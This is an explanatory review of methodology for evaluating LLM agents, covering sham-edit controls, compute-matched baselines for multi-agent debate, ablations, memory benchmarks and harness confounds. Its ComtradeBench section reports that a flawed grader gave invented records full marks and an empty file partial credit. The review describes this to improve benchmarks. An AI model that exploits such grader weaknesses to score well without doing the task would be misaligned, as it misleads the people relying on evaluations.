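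A sufficient pair of cells shows whether the model follows the ideal policy, but not which of the other six it follows if it doesn't. The pair is also sufficient only if the model behaves in one of the seven listed ways. Luo and colleagues define the property by the 36 responses themselves, so recording all 36 is enough to determine whether any fixed policy has it. A model that guessed at random among the three letters would pass both cells of a given problem one time in nine.

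### What two real models did

The audit needs no model, but Luo and colleagues also gave the problems to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two small models from 2024. Their pilot had 24 groups of problems, and each answer-changing edit changed the correct answer from TRUE or FALSE to UNKNOWN. The models solved 40.3% of the originals. When they had solved the original, they kept their answer after the sham edit 91.8% of the time, but switched to UNKNOWN after the answer-changing edit only 16.8% of the time. They answered all three versions correctly in only 5.6% of 576 sets.

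That result is consistent with a model that never updates, but also with one that updates and avoids answering UNKNOWN, an explanation that was not on the list. A larger check with 48 groups could distinguish the two, because its edits covered all six possible changes among the three answers. In that check, the models solved 62.0% of the original problems (95% interval 60.0% to 64.2%) and responded correctly to the edits in 32.4% of the sets (30.4% to 34.5%). On problems from a second source, the figures were 64.6% and 33.1%.

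Much of the 30-point gap comes from how the two figures are defined. A set counts only if the model answers the original correctly, so the second figure can never exceed the first, and two correct answers are harder to get than one. If a model solved each original and each answer-changing version with probability 0.62, independently, and never reacted to a sham, it would respond correctly in 0.62² ≈ 0.384 of the sets. The observed 0.324 is not far below that. The result supports Luo and colleagues' main point, that accuracy on original problems does not determine how well a model responds to edits. It is weaker evidence that these models ignore edits. The pilot's 16.8% against 91.8% is more direct evidence of that, subject to the doubt about UNKNOWN.

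None of the pilot's 48 combinations of model and problem group met the strictest criterion, which covered all 36 cells. But 140 of Llama's 144 sets of written answers were invalid, so none of its 24 groups could have had the six valid sets required, regardless of the model's understanding. When the researchers restricted the models to valid answers, the gap between accuracy and correct response remained for both.

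### What a sham edit has to match

In these experiments, the answer-changing edit replaced a fact, whereas the sham edit added one. A model that answered UNKNOWN whenever a fact was replaced and ignored added facts would have matched the ideal policy throughout the pilot without following the logic. A sham edit that also replaced a fact would expose such a model. In the problem about Mara, for example, the researcher could replace "Tom has a bicycle" with "Tom has a boat", which leaves the answer at TRUE.

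Luo and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and note that the two kinds of edit also differed in length and wording. Two people independently judged 96 edited problems and agreed on every answer. Their agreement is good evidence that the edits had the intended effect on the logic, but it doesn't remove the surface differences between the two kinds. The experiment therefore shows how the models behaved under these edits, but cannot isolate the effect of a change in meaning.

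The choice of control can reverse a conclusion. Researchers often look for bias by changing one detail of a prompt and counting how many answers change. When Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1%. A test with only the gender swap cannot show whether a model reacts to gender or to any rewording.

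A sham edit also has to be about as large as the real one. For a question about whether patients could manage at home, a Llama model changed 6% of its answers when a paraphrase altered 5% of the text and 14% when it altered 60%. Yang and colleagues therefore matched each paraphrase to the real edit by the share of text altered, and rechecked a study that had found models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, all for added expressive language, such as exclamations, in the smaller of two models. Comparing each edit with the model's ordinary variation between runs was not enough, since 14 of 24 effects exceeded that variation but 12 of those 14 disappeared when the edits were compared with paraphrases.

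A very disruptive sham could also hide real effects. Yang and colleagues checked for this by swapping the gender and then asking whether the patient was male. The smaller model changed 87% of its answers, 84 points more than after a paraphrase. Their method also found a real bias when a model had to say whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. Changing a man's biography to a woman's lowered the odds of "professor" by roughly 40%, although the final answer rarely changed. So the method can detect effects, including fairly subtle ones. But paraphrases can alter the meaning of a medical description, which makes the test too strict, and the medical datasets were small. The failed tests mean that Yang and colleagues could not distinguish the gender swap from rewording with these data, so gender may still have some effect of its own.

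### When the record is the same either way

Sometimes nobody can obtain the missing observation before a decision is due. *Post-Audit Mirage* (Behera and Payal, 2026) works out how badly any decision rule must do in that case. In one example, a hospital tests a rule that gives on-call clinicians a temporary token for exporting records. In a safe world, every token expires before the next shift. In a harmful world, a separate program renews some of the tokens, and a later change sends more records from a small group of patients through those tokens. The stored tests show the same requests and no violations in both worlds.

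Suppose a rule looks at this record and deploys the update with probability *p*, holds it back with probability *q*, and abstains with probability *r*. The record is identical in the two worlds, so these probabilities are too. Deploying is the error in the harmful world, and holding back is the error in the safe one. Since *p* + *q* = 1 − *r*, the larger of the two must be at least half of that:

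$$\max(p, q) \geq \frac{1 - r}{2}$$

If the rule abstains 20% of the time, *p* and *q* add up to 0.8. Its worst-case error rate is lowest when both are 0.4, so it must be wrong at least 40% of the time in at least one of the two worlds. If it favors deployment, with *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.1, its error rate in the harmful world is 70%. Only a rule that always abstains lowers the bound to zero. The memory team would face the same problem if it used two pass rates to decide whether to credit the notes or the longer prompt.

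The bound applies to the worse of the two worlds and does not account for how common each is. If harmful worlds are rare, a rule that always deploys will seldom be wrong, but evidence that they are rare has to come from outside the record. Behera and Payal present the bound as a standard argument applied to agents. Their experiment on 272 pairs of simulated worlds mainly confirms that they built it correctly. The records in each pair matched byte for byte, so each of the nine decision rules had to choose the same action in both worlds, and did.

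The experiments with new data are more informative. A monitor that recorded harm to each group after deployment could eventually tell safe updates from harmful ones, because the two worlds no longer produced the same observations. But such a test may need more data than a team can collect. Across 18 settings that varied the size of the difference, how rare the affected group was and how many outcomes were missing, the monitor became reliable within 20,000 observations in only four.

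A published benchmark, DiscoverPhysics, has a similar defect in its marking scheme. AI agents run experiments in simulated worlds and try to discover the laws of motion. To pass, an agent must predict the motion accurately and also satisfy a model judge with its explanation. In two of the eleven public worlds, full marks go to agents that attribute the force to a "fractional operator" and not to an ordinary power law. Shetty and Braga-Neto (2026), in *LLM-IDEA*, show that the two are the same force:

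$$F \propto r^{-(3 - 2\alpha)} = r^{-n}, \qquad n = 3 - 2\alpha$$

Here *r* is distance. With α = 0.5, for example, both descriptions give an inverse-square force, and no experiment available to the agent can distinguish them.

Shetty and Braga-Neto then looked at published results for 13 models. In these two worlds, all 15 model results with accurate predictions failed on the explanation, compared with 5 of 9 in worlds where the benchmark's default experiment could settle every graded claim. This comparison is weaker than it looks because 11 of the 15 come from a single world, where the marking scheme also describes the force as fading slowly with distance when the simulated force fades quickly. Without that world, the figures are 4 of 4 against 5 of 9, a difference that chance could easily produce. The case against the marking scheme doesn't depend on these failure rates, because it follows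 from the equation.

An agent stuck on the fractional operator needs a kind of experiment that the benchmark doesn't offer. Low scores alone would not have revealed this, because no model did well at explaining a world with hidden matter even though the permitted experiments could determine its law. In three other worlds, the default experiment could not settle every graded claim, but a different permitted experiment could.

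### Rivals that nobody listed

These verdicts all depend on which possible behaviours or experiments someone listed. Adding a behaviour to the list can create a collision but cannot remove one. If a team finds that its test cannot separate memory from prompt length, listing more rivals will not change that, though recording something new might. If the test separates every rival on the list, a rival added later could still create a collision.

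Pierre Duhem argued that refuting one theory does not prove its rival, because both may be wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists had compared the speed of light in air and in water to decide whether light was a stream of particles or a wave, and the result went against the particle theory. Duhem asked of light, "is it forbidden to be anything else at all?" The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him and describes two later positions. P. K. Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted their evidence just as well and later replaced the accepted ones, so they are probably failing to do so now. Philip Kitcher replies that the mere possibility of a rival is no reason to give up a theory, and that a critic should produce one.

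For language models, Kitcher's demand is often easy to meet. The model that avoids UNKNOWN and the model that reacts only to replaced facts each took one sentence to describe, and neither is far-fetched. In Zhu and Chang's hotel experiment, the two groups of agents had different forms for making offers, which shows that people who design a study can miss a rival. It makes sense for a team to ask outsiders to challenge its list of rivals before running the test, and to record more observations than the minimum needed, since the extra ones may help reveal a rival that nobody has named.

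The memory team's contract has a gap of this kind. Its neutral notes control for length, but the real notes might help only because they remind the agent of its task, by repeating details from the problem report that are still in its prompt. The agent would then do better with the real notes than with the neutral ones, which contain nothing about the task, even if it never used anything it had found earlier. A fourth version of the agent could receive equally long passages from the problem report at the same points. If the agent does use what it found earlier, it should do better with the real notes than with these reminders too. With 400 tasks and five attempts at each, the extra version would add 2,000 attempts to the 6,000 already planned.

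## The comparison: baselines, equal resources and removed components

An improvement is a difference between two scores, so it depends on the baseline (the system that a team compares its new one with) as much as on the change. A weak baseline can produce an impressive gain. So can a baseline that uses fewer resources than the new system, and this imbalance is common because a new component often makes a system do more work. The hypothetical team's agent might have solved just as many tasks without its memory module if the team had let it use the extra tokens and steps in some other way.

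Researchers have argued about this most over multi-agent systems, in which several instances of a model exchange messages. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that such a system beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal research benchmark while using about 15 times as many tokens. The improvement may be due to the use of several agents or to the extra tokens.

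### A debate and its own first round

In a multi-agent debate, each agent answers a question, reads the other agents' answers and then answers again. After the last round, the most common answer wins. A single agent has neither the discussion nor the vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated their effects by taking a vote on the agents' first answers, before the discussion. The experiment used five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions, including arithmetic, GSM8K and medical exams, and was repeated with a second model. In the version below, the debating agents revised their answers twice.

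| Accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 0.720 | 0.620 | 0.670 |
| Debate | 0.738 | 0.693 | 0.715 |
| Vote on the first answers | 0.769 | 0.724 | 0.747 |

Debate beats a single run by 0.045, but the vote alone beats a single run by 0.076. The agents would have scored about 0.03 higher if they had voted without talking, so debate's gain over a single run is not evidence that discussion helps.

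Debate did worse than the vote in seven of the 14 pairs of model and question set, better in six and the same in one. About half of the total deficit comes from Qwen on arithmetic, which scored 0.76 after debate and 0.99 with the vote. Without that pair, the average deficit is 0.016. The results are good evidence that voting produced most of the apparent gain, but much weaker evidence that debate does harm.

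Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why debate might add so little. They treat an agent's belief as a tally. Suppose the tally is three for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so the agent answers correctly 60% of the time. It then reads five answers, its own included, from agents with the same belief. On average three of these are right, so the expected tally becomes six to four, which is still 60%. A belief whose expected value never changes is called a martingale. By contrast, if five independent agents are each right 60% of the time on a question with two options, a majority vote is right about 68% of the time.

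The argument assumes that a wrong answer influences an agent as much as a right one. Debate can raise accuracy if good arguments persuade agents more often than bad ones do. Choi and colleagues improved accuracy by giving correct answers more influence.

### Which baselines can establish a gain

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) turns this kind of comparison into a general procedure called Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation. Evaluators record six resources for each system: thinking tokens (those a model generates while reasoning before it answers), total tokens read and written, money, time, independent samples, and calls to outside tools or checkers. Two systems can rarely match on all six, so evaluators choose which ones to match before seeing any results.

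If a baseline does at least as well as the system while using no more of the chosen resources, the result rules out a gain from communication. Showing such a gain requires the system to beat a baseline that used at least as much of those resources. If the baseline used less, the system's extra resources could explain the win. Choi and colleagues compared debate with a vote that used only the debate's first round, and so necessarily used fewer resources. Their comparison could rule out a gain from discussion, but it could not have established one if debate had won.

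An accounting identity splits the apparent gain in two:

$$p_A - p_G = \big[p_A - f(B_A)\big] + \big[f(B_A) - p_G\big]$$

Here $p_A$ is the accuracy of the multi-agent system, $p_G$ is that of a single run, and $f(B_A)$ is the best accuracy that anyone could get from the system's budget, $B_A$, without communication. The first bracket is the effect of coordination and the second is the effect of spending more. The equation is true whatever *f* is, because *f* cancels, and nobody observes *f* directly. Choi and colleagues' vote puts it at 0.747 or more. With that value, the split is

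$$0.045 = -0.031 + 0.076$$

A better use of the same budget would raise *f* and make the first term more negative. Ignoring random variation, the discussion therefore contributed at most −0.031.

To establish a gain, the vote would have to be large enough to use as many tokens as the debate. For *K* agents and *T* rounds, with the first answers counted as round one, the number of samples is

$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r$$

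One sample consists of reading the prompt and writing one answer, and *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in a sample. If five agents debate for two rounds and each answer is as long as the prompt, *r* = 0.5. The agents answer ten times in total, which uses as many tokens as ten samples. In the second round, each agent also reads the other four agents' answers, which adds 20 answers at half a sample each, or ten more samples. The baseline should therefore be a vote over 20 samples, four times the number of agents. Choi and colleagues' agents each answered three times, so their baseline would need 35 samples at the same value of *r*.

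Two methods that use the same number of tokens can cost different amounts. In the 20-sample example, the vote generates twice as many answers as the debate, which uses more of its tokens as input. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, the vote costs 50% more than the debate, and a vote over about 13 samples would cost the same as the debate.

### Results with larger or equal budgets

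Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied these rules to the published tables of nine studies. Five of the studies supplied 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system had beaten a single run. In 53 of these, the advantage disappeared when the baseline was a vote or another method that uses several samples. By the paper's main estimate, only 15 of those 53 wins had been too large to be chance. The other 70 wins remained, but often against a baseline that used fewer resources. Under the rules, 7 of the 358 multi-agent configurations in the five studies show a gain, a gain is ruled out for 244, and 107 are undecided. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, and one paper supplied half of the 358 configurations, so the counts do not measure how often multi-agent systems help in general.

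The same paper reports a new experiment with a small Llama model and 250 hard exam questions. A three-round debate among five agents had an accuracy of 0.567. A vote over 16 samples scored 0.581 and used about 30% fewer tokens, though the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. All five debaters ended with the same wrong answer on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

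*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared a single agent with five multi-agent designs, giving each the same thinking-token budget. The tests used four models and questions that require linking several facts. With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 0.390, debate 0.380 and a chain of agents working in sequence 0.376. With 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, the single agent fell to 0.290, behind debate at 0.370 and the chain at 0.364. Tran and Kiela conclude that a single agent matches or beats the alternatives at every budget except the smallest.

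Their explanation starts from the fact that agents write their messages from the context, the text that a single agent would have in front of it. If *Y* is the correct answer, *C* the context and *M* the messages, the messages cannot contain more information about the answer than the context does:

$$I(Y; C) \geq I(Y; M)$$

This guarantees an advantage or a tie only for a model that makes perfect use of the text it is given. Tran and Kiela acknowledge that a real model can overlook a fact in a long text, and that a short message from another agent may then serve it better. Even a model that has all the relevant facts must still work out what follows from them, and several agents may do more of that reasoning.

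With equal budgets, Gemini 2.5 produced less visible reasoning as a single agent than in the multi-agent designs, which made several calls. The single agent stopped well short of its budget. Tran and Kiela therefore added a version of the single agent that had to consider several interpretations of the question before answering, which mainly improved the Gemini models. A team that matches only the budgets should check how much each system used.

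Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) found much larger effects in both directions in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design, with the same tools and maximum number of reasoning steps. On financial analysis, agents working under a coordinator scored 0.631, against 0.349 for a single agent, a relative gain of 80.8%. On planning tasks set in the game Minecraft, the worst multi-agent design scored 0.170, against 0.568 for a single agent, a relative loss of 70%.

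Many of the planning tasks were short sequences of steps, with little work to divide among agents. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the material into place and crafted the object. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see. In financial research, the agents had separate things to look up at the same time.

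Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. This threshold is a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explained only about 37% of the variation in results it had not been fitted to, and two of the six benchmarks had only 20 tasks per combination. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule in about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations, giving each system the same allowance of written tokens. They concluded that a single agent should be the default in that setting.

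Communication can help more when the agents start with different information. If they all read the same prompt, their messages cannot add any facts to it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested agents with different information on puzzles in which all five agents saw four clues pointing to a wrong answer, and each also saw two of six clues pointing to the right one. Debate solved 18.2% of the puzzles. A vote over 30 answers from agents that never communicated, using nearly the same number of tokens, solved 1.0%. But a single agent that saw every clue solved 92.5% with about a thirtieth of the tokens. Splitting the evidence makes sense only if something prevents one agent from having all of it, such as privacy rules or a text too long for one prompt.

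### Speed, money and results

A buyer may object that equal tokens is the wrong standard. A company that needs a report by noon cares when it arrives, and if the report is valuable enough, fifteen times the tokens may be a minor expense. A single agent may also be unable to use a larger budget. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi told the small Llama model to think for longer, it used slightly fewer tokens than before. Several agents can turn extra computing into extra work, and a test with equal tokens removes that advantage.

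The objection is sound for a system claim. The buyer should compare the systems on whatever is scarce, which may be time or money, and PACE allows for that. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) makes this kind of practical comparison. In it, teams of small models under an orchestrator, a model that divides up the work, beat much larger single models on tasks that rely heavily on tools, even when the larger models also had tools. This result is useful to a buyer who can run only small models, whatever the reason for it.

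But the objection does not support the claim that communication produced the result, and the buyer should still look at other ways to spend the same money. A vote is often cheaper than a debate. It is often faster too, because its samples can all run at once, while each round of a debate has to wait for the previous one. In the experiment with exam questions, voting on the first answers would have used 78.4% fewer tokens than the debate and changed accuracy by −0.8 percentage points (95% interval −5.1 to 3.4). The debate had already produced those answers, so this baseline required no new samples.

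Voting only works when answers can match, and two research reports never will. For open-ended work, the closest baseline is a set of independent drafts, plus one more call that takes them all as input and writes the final version. That last call involves a small amount of communication. If a full multi-agent system does no better than this baseline with equal resources, its other components add no measurable benefit.

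Design effort can also be unequal. A team may try many versions of its own system but run the baseline once with default settings. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated a search over 20 designs, none of which had a real advantage. The usual procedure, which tests the best design without accounting for the search that selected it, still certified a gain 24.6% of the time.

The memory team's contract sets equal limits, but the team should also record what each version uses. If the version with the module uses more, the team can raise the limits for the version without it, and should check that that version then uses at least as much.

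### Removing and adding components

Giving the baseline and the new system equal resources rules out extra resources as the cause of an improvement, but if the system has several new components, the comparison doesn't show which of them helped. In a leave-one-out ablation, researchers remove one component from the full system. In an add-one ablation, they add that component alone to the system without any of the new components. The two methods can give very different estimates of the same component's effect.

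Suppose the memory team also adds a step in which the agent rereads its code before submitting it. The agent solves 52% of tasks with neither component, 58% with either one alone and 59% with both. Taking memory out of the full system costs one point, which suggests that it hardly matters. Adding it to the bare agent gains six points, nearly the whole improvement. The two components mostly rescue the same tasks, so either can stand in for the other. The interaction measures this overlap:

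$$Y_{AB} - Y_A - Y_B + Y_0 = 59 - 58 - 58 + 52 = -5$$

$Y_{AB}$ is the score with both components, $Y_A$ and $Y_B$ are the scores with only one, and $Y_0$ is the score with neither. A positive interaction means the components help more together than their separate effects suggest. Showing this requires testing all four versions. For five components, leave-one-out ablations need six versions, including the full system, while testing every combination needs 32.

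Kim and colleagues chose their multi-agent designs so that two components, a coordinator and direct messages between agents, appear in every combination. These are the average scores on financial analysis, where a single agent scored 0.349:

| | No direct messages | Direct messages |
|---|---|---|
| No coordinator | about 0.55 | 0.609 |
| Coordinator | 0.631 | 0.604 |

A coordinator added about 0.08 when the agents could not message each other and nothing when they could, an interaction of about −0.09. The version with neither component, in which agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs, still achieved about 70% of the largest gain. So even on the benchmark where multi-agent systems did best, most of the improvement did not depend on the agents communicating. However, the designs also differed in how they reached a final answer, so the table does not perfectly isolate the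 effects of the coordinator and messaging.

Readers should also check that a result reported as an ablation came from removing the component. In *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) discusses Voyager, a Minecraft agent that stores working code as reusable skills, and attributes a 15.3-fold slowdown to removing this skill library. But a table in the same survey gives 15.3 as Voyager's lead over earlier Minecraft agents. If the table is right, the figure reflects every difference between Voyager and those agents, and the library's share of it is unknown.

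Sometimes an ablation finds no effect because the benchmark has few or no cases where the component could make a difference. In *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents*, Kerestecioglu, Robsky and colleagues (2026) tested a memory system on LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories. One component updates old memories when new information contradicts them. Accuracy was 75.8% with it and 76.8% without it, but the histories contained few real contradictions. Another component takes weeks of repeated use to have any effect, so the benchmark could not test it. Kerestecioglu and colleagues acknowledge these limits and claim no benchmark evidence for either component.

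They also varied how much memory the system gets. With target sizes of 50,000, 25,000 and 10,000 tokens, accuracy was 76.2%, 76.8% and 57.0%. Testing only at 25,000 tokens would have made forgetting look harmless. Santos varied how many workers shared the five decisions in a tax calculation, while keeping the tools, checks and model the same. One worker with all five decisions got 72% right, the two intermediate arrangements got 83%, and five workers with one decision each got 77%. A single agent with a matched token budget scored 6.5 points below the intermediate reference arrangement, but the interval for the difference included zero. Santos therefore reports, under a rule fixed in advance, that the larger prompt budget could explain the intermediate arrangement's advantage.

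Varying the amount of a resource, such as prompt length, can also test a particular explanation for an improvement. If the memory module helps by returning facts that have dropped out of the agent's prompt, its advantage should shrink as the team allows longer prompts, and disappear once the whole attempt fits. *BUDGETBENCH* (Rao and Jaggi, 2026) presents a harness suited to this test. It gives each memory method between 2,000 and 32,000 tokens per call and keeps the model and tasks the same. The pilot runs were too small to settle whether selected memories do better than the full history.

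### A placebo for messages

Removing a component also removes its side effects. Without messages from other agents, an agent has a shorter prompt and nothing to make it reconsider, so the comparison needs placebo messages, like the memory team's neutral notes. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's placebo debate, each agent received messages from a debate about a different question, and a program cut or repeated those messages to match the length of the real ones. On the exam questions, the real debate scored 0.567 and the placebo debate 0.550, so the messages' relevance made little difference.

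On the puzzles with divided clues, agents scored 24.8% with placebo messages and 18.2% with real debate. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. Agents that voted without communicating scored far below 25% because the clues they all shared pointed to the same wrong answer. Anything that made agents abandon that answer could therefore raise the score. In the logs, when an agent and all four of its peers chose that answer, the agent gave it up 4.4% of the time in the real debate and 63.0% of the time after placebo messages. The agents mentioned every private clue in only 6% of puzzles. Debate did beat the vote, but there is little sign that it did so by pooling the agents' clues.

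The placebo used 48% more tokens than the real debate on these puzzles. The same four names were also the options in every puzzle, so a message about another puzzle could still push an agent towards one of them. For these reasons, the comparison cannot show that irrelevant messages are better than real ones. The memory team would have a similar problem if it borrowed notes from a different coding task, because a plausible file name from the wrong project could mislead the agent. That is a reason to keep the neutral notes in the team's contract free of information about any task.

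### Comparing memory systems

A company that sells agent memory faces all of these problems at once. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLake on MemoryArena*, compared their own product, MemoryLake, with three alternatives. Mem0 extracts facts from earlier work and stores them. Vector retrieval stores pieces of the original text and finds those most similar to the current question. The last alternative puts the full history into the prompt. The benchmark, MemoryArena, consists of linked tasks in which later steps depend on earlier ones. All four systems used the same agent, the same model name, the same tasks and the same scoring. These are the numbers of tasks completed:

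| | MemoryLake | Mem0 | Vector retrieval | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 9 of 40 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Physics | 12 of 20 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Multi-step search | 4 of 20 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Travel planning | 0 of 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shopping | 0 of 150 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the five rates | 20.5% | 13.0% | 13.5% | 13.6% |

MemoryLake's lead in the average comes from a few tasks. It is one task ahead of its closest rival in mathematics, three in physics and one in search. Because each subject counts equally, one physics problem moves the average by a percentage point. Zhan and colleagues do not claim statistical significance.

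Zhan and colleagues also don't claim to have shown why MemoryLake did better. Swapping the memory system changes what the agent stores, how the system condenses and retrieves it, how much text enters the prompt and how many extra model calls it makes. They did not match tokens or cost. They hypothesize that MemoryLake helps by always keeping confirmed conclusions from earlier steps available, but state that the experiment does not isolate this effect. An add-one test could isolate it by pasting those conclusions into every prompt of the vector-retrieval system. If that closed the gap, the rest of MemoryLake would not be needed to explain its lead.

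MemoryLake and the vector baseline search with different embedders, the models that convert text into numbers so that software can find similar passages. Running vector retrieval with MemoryLake's embedder would show how much that difference matters. Zhan and colleagues argue that it probably doesn't favour their product, because its embedder's special strengths, such as handling many languages, don't matter in these tasks. That is plausible, but nobody has done the run that would test it.

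The Mem0 result shows how a technical fault can create a weak baseline. Mem0's service rejects any entry above 100,000 tokens, and some entries in the search tasks were more than twice that size. In the original run, Mem0 never reached the final question and scored 0 of 20. Zhan and colleagues shortened its entries and ran it again, and it scored the 3 of 20 shown in the table. The zero would have made MemoryLake look better, so the correction counts in their favour, although they all work for the company. Because its entries were shortened, Mem0 ran under slightly different conditions from the other systems.

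Researchers also dispute whether memory benchmarks measure memory. In *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory*, Petrov, Gusak and colleagues (2026) criticize LongMemEval and LoCoMo, another benchmark built on long conversations, for mixing memory with reasoning. One LoCoMo question asks what John's financial status might be, and the stored answer is "Middle-class or wealthy". The only evidence is John's remark that his children have so much while others don't. Another asks whether Caroline would be likely to own Dr. Seuss books. The conversation mentions her collection of children's classics, but no one says she owns any Dr. Seuss books. A system could remember every word of both conversations and still get these questions wrong.

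The complaint is strongest when someone treats a score as a direct measure of memory. It is weaker when comparing two memory systems that pass what they find to the same model, because the model has to make the same inferences either way. But many memory systems, including MemoryLake, use a language model to process what they store, so some of the reasoning may happen inside the memory system. Replacing one memory system with another would then change that reasoning too.

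Petrov and colleagues also sell a memory product. On their own benchmark of facts, updates and counts, it scored 97.1% and the best rival scored 87.2%. They acknowledge that their tests are deliberately structured, which suits a product that stores facts in fixed fields. It can also make sense to test memory together with other abilities. Du describes a shift from tests of recall to tests in which agents must use what they remember, and the two kinds of test can give different rankings. In MemoryArena's search tasks, Mem0 got more individual steps right than MemoryLake but fewer final answers, though Mem0's shortened entries make that comparison uncertain.

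A team can keep realistic questions and still separate the two abilities by adding two control runs. In one, the model gets no history. In the other, it gets exactly the passages that contain the evidence. If *N* and *E* are the scores in these runs and *M* is the score with the memory system, the share of the possible benefit that the system delivers is

$$\frac{M - N}{E - N}$$

If a model scores 30% without history, 54% with the memory system and 70% with the evidence supplied, the memory system provides 24 of the 40 points gained by supplying the evidence, or 60%. The model misses the remaining 30% of questions even with the evidence. Better memory is unlikely to help with those, whether the cause is poor reasoning or a wrong answer key. Petrov and colleagues cite an estimate that about 6.4% of the answers in LoCoMo's key are wrong.

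## The harness: whether the model or the software around it earned the score

Zhan and colleagues at least ran all four memory systems in the same agent with the same model. Public leaderboards for agents often lack that control. They list entries by model even though teams use different harnesses, and readers assume the top entry has the best model. That conclusion requires evidence that the ranking would hold in other reasonable harnesses.

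### What a harness can do for a model

In ComtradeBench, a 2026 benchmark, an agent must download trade records from a simulated web service that delivers them in pages. Some requests fail and need repeating, some records arrive twice, and some rows are totals that don't belong in the data. The agent then submits the cleaned records with a short description and a log of its work.

In the benchmark's original harness, ordinary code did nearly all of the task. It requested the pages one by one, waited and retried when a request failed, removed the duplicates and totals, and assembled and submitted the file. The model filled in a few blanks, such as which query to run. Yet the benchmark included failed requests and duplicate records to test how well the model handled them.

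A harness can also lower a model's score. In two of the three harnesses in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the agent and the grader used different copies of Node, a program that runs JavaScript. In 13 attempts, the agent rebuilt a component with its own copy and the grader then crashed. The leaderboard would have counted these crashes as failures by the model.

### The ComtradeBench audit

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues audited their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (September 2026). Two leading models, Kimi and Claude, tied on its leaderboard at 97.5 out of 100, but a script that used no language model scored 96.8. Two much smaller models, one with ten times as many parameters as the other, got identical scores on every repeat of one task.

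The harness explains the ties. Separately, the grader never compared the submitted records with the true ones. It awarded the 30 of 100 points for correctness by comparing the number of submitted rows with the number the agent said it had submitted, and it gave points for robustness if the log mentioned a retry. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues gave it three prepared submissions, each with a tidy description and log. Correct records and invented records in the right format both scored 0.987 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an empty file scored 0.648. Giving the correct records a contradictory description lowered their score by 0.398.

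They built a replacement for each part. The new harness leaves the retries, the filtering and the submission to the model. The new grader can compare a submission with the true records, because a program generates those records and can generate them again. It uses the F1 score, which combines precision *P*, the share of submitted records that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of the true records that the agent submitted:

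$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

An agent that submits only correct records but misses 30% of them scores 2 × 1 × 0.7 / 1.7 ≈ 0.824. Duplicates and totals count as errors.

To see whether both replacements were necessary, they ran seven models five times in each harness on the task with duplicate records and scored every attempt with both graders.

| | Original grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| **Original harness**, each of the seven models | 0.987 | 1.000 |
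| **New harness** | | |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.781 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.523 | 0.000 |

Replacing only the grader cannot separate the models, because in the original harness all seven submitted byte-for-byte identical files. Replacing only the harness separates them, but the scores often don't reflect whether their records were correct. Four models submitted perfect records, yet the original grader gave them scores from 0.768 to 0.948, so it must have been marking other things, such as their logs. Llama had no correct records and still got more than half marks. Both the harness and the grader must be replaced for the scores to depend on what the model did and whether it was right.

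Four of the seven models still tie at the top of this one task. Over five tasks with ten runs each, the repaired benchmark separated eight models much better, with scores from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0.000 for Llama and Qwen2.5-7B. It also exposed a weakness in GPT-4o, which began the duplicates task by asking for page 0, although the service numbers its pages from 1. In 14 of 30 attempts it then tried page 1 and solved the task, but in the other 16 it repeated the same request several times and submitted an empty file. The original harness had hidden this weakness by requesting each page itself.

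The faulty grader also produced a misleading result in an experiment that the same researchers had preregistered. They predicted that faults which build up during a task would hurt agents more than steady faults with the same average. GPT-5's scores from the preregistered grader supported this prediction, with a difference of 0.011 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.023), but its records were equally accurate in both conditions. Preregistration prevented the researchers from changing the grader after seeing the results, but did not ensure that the grader was good.

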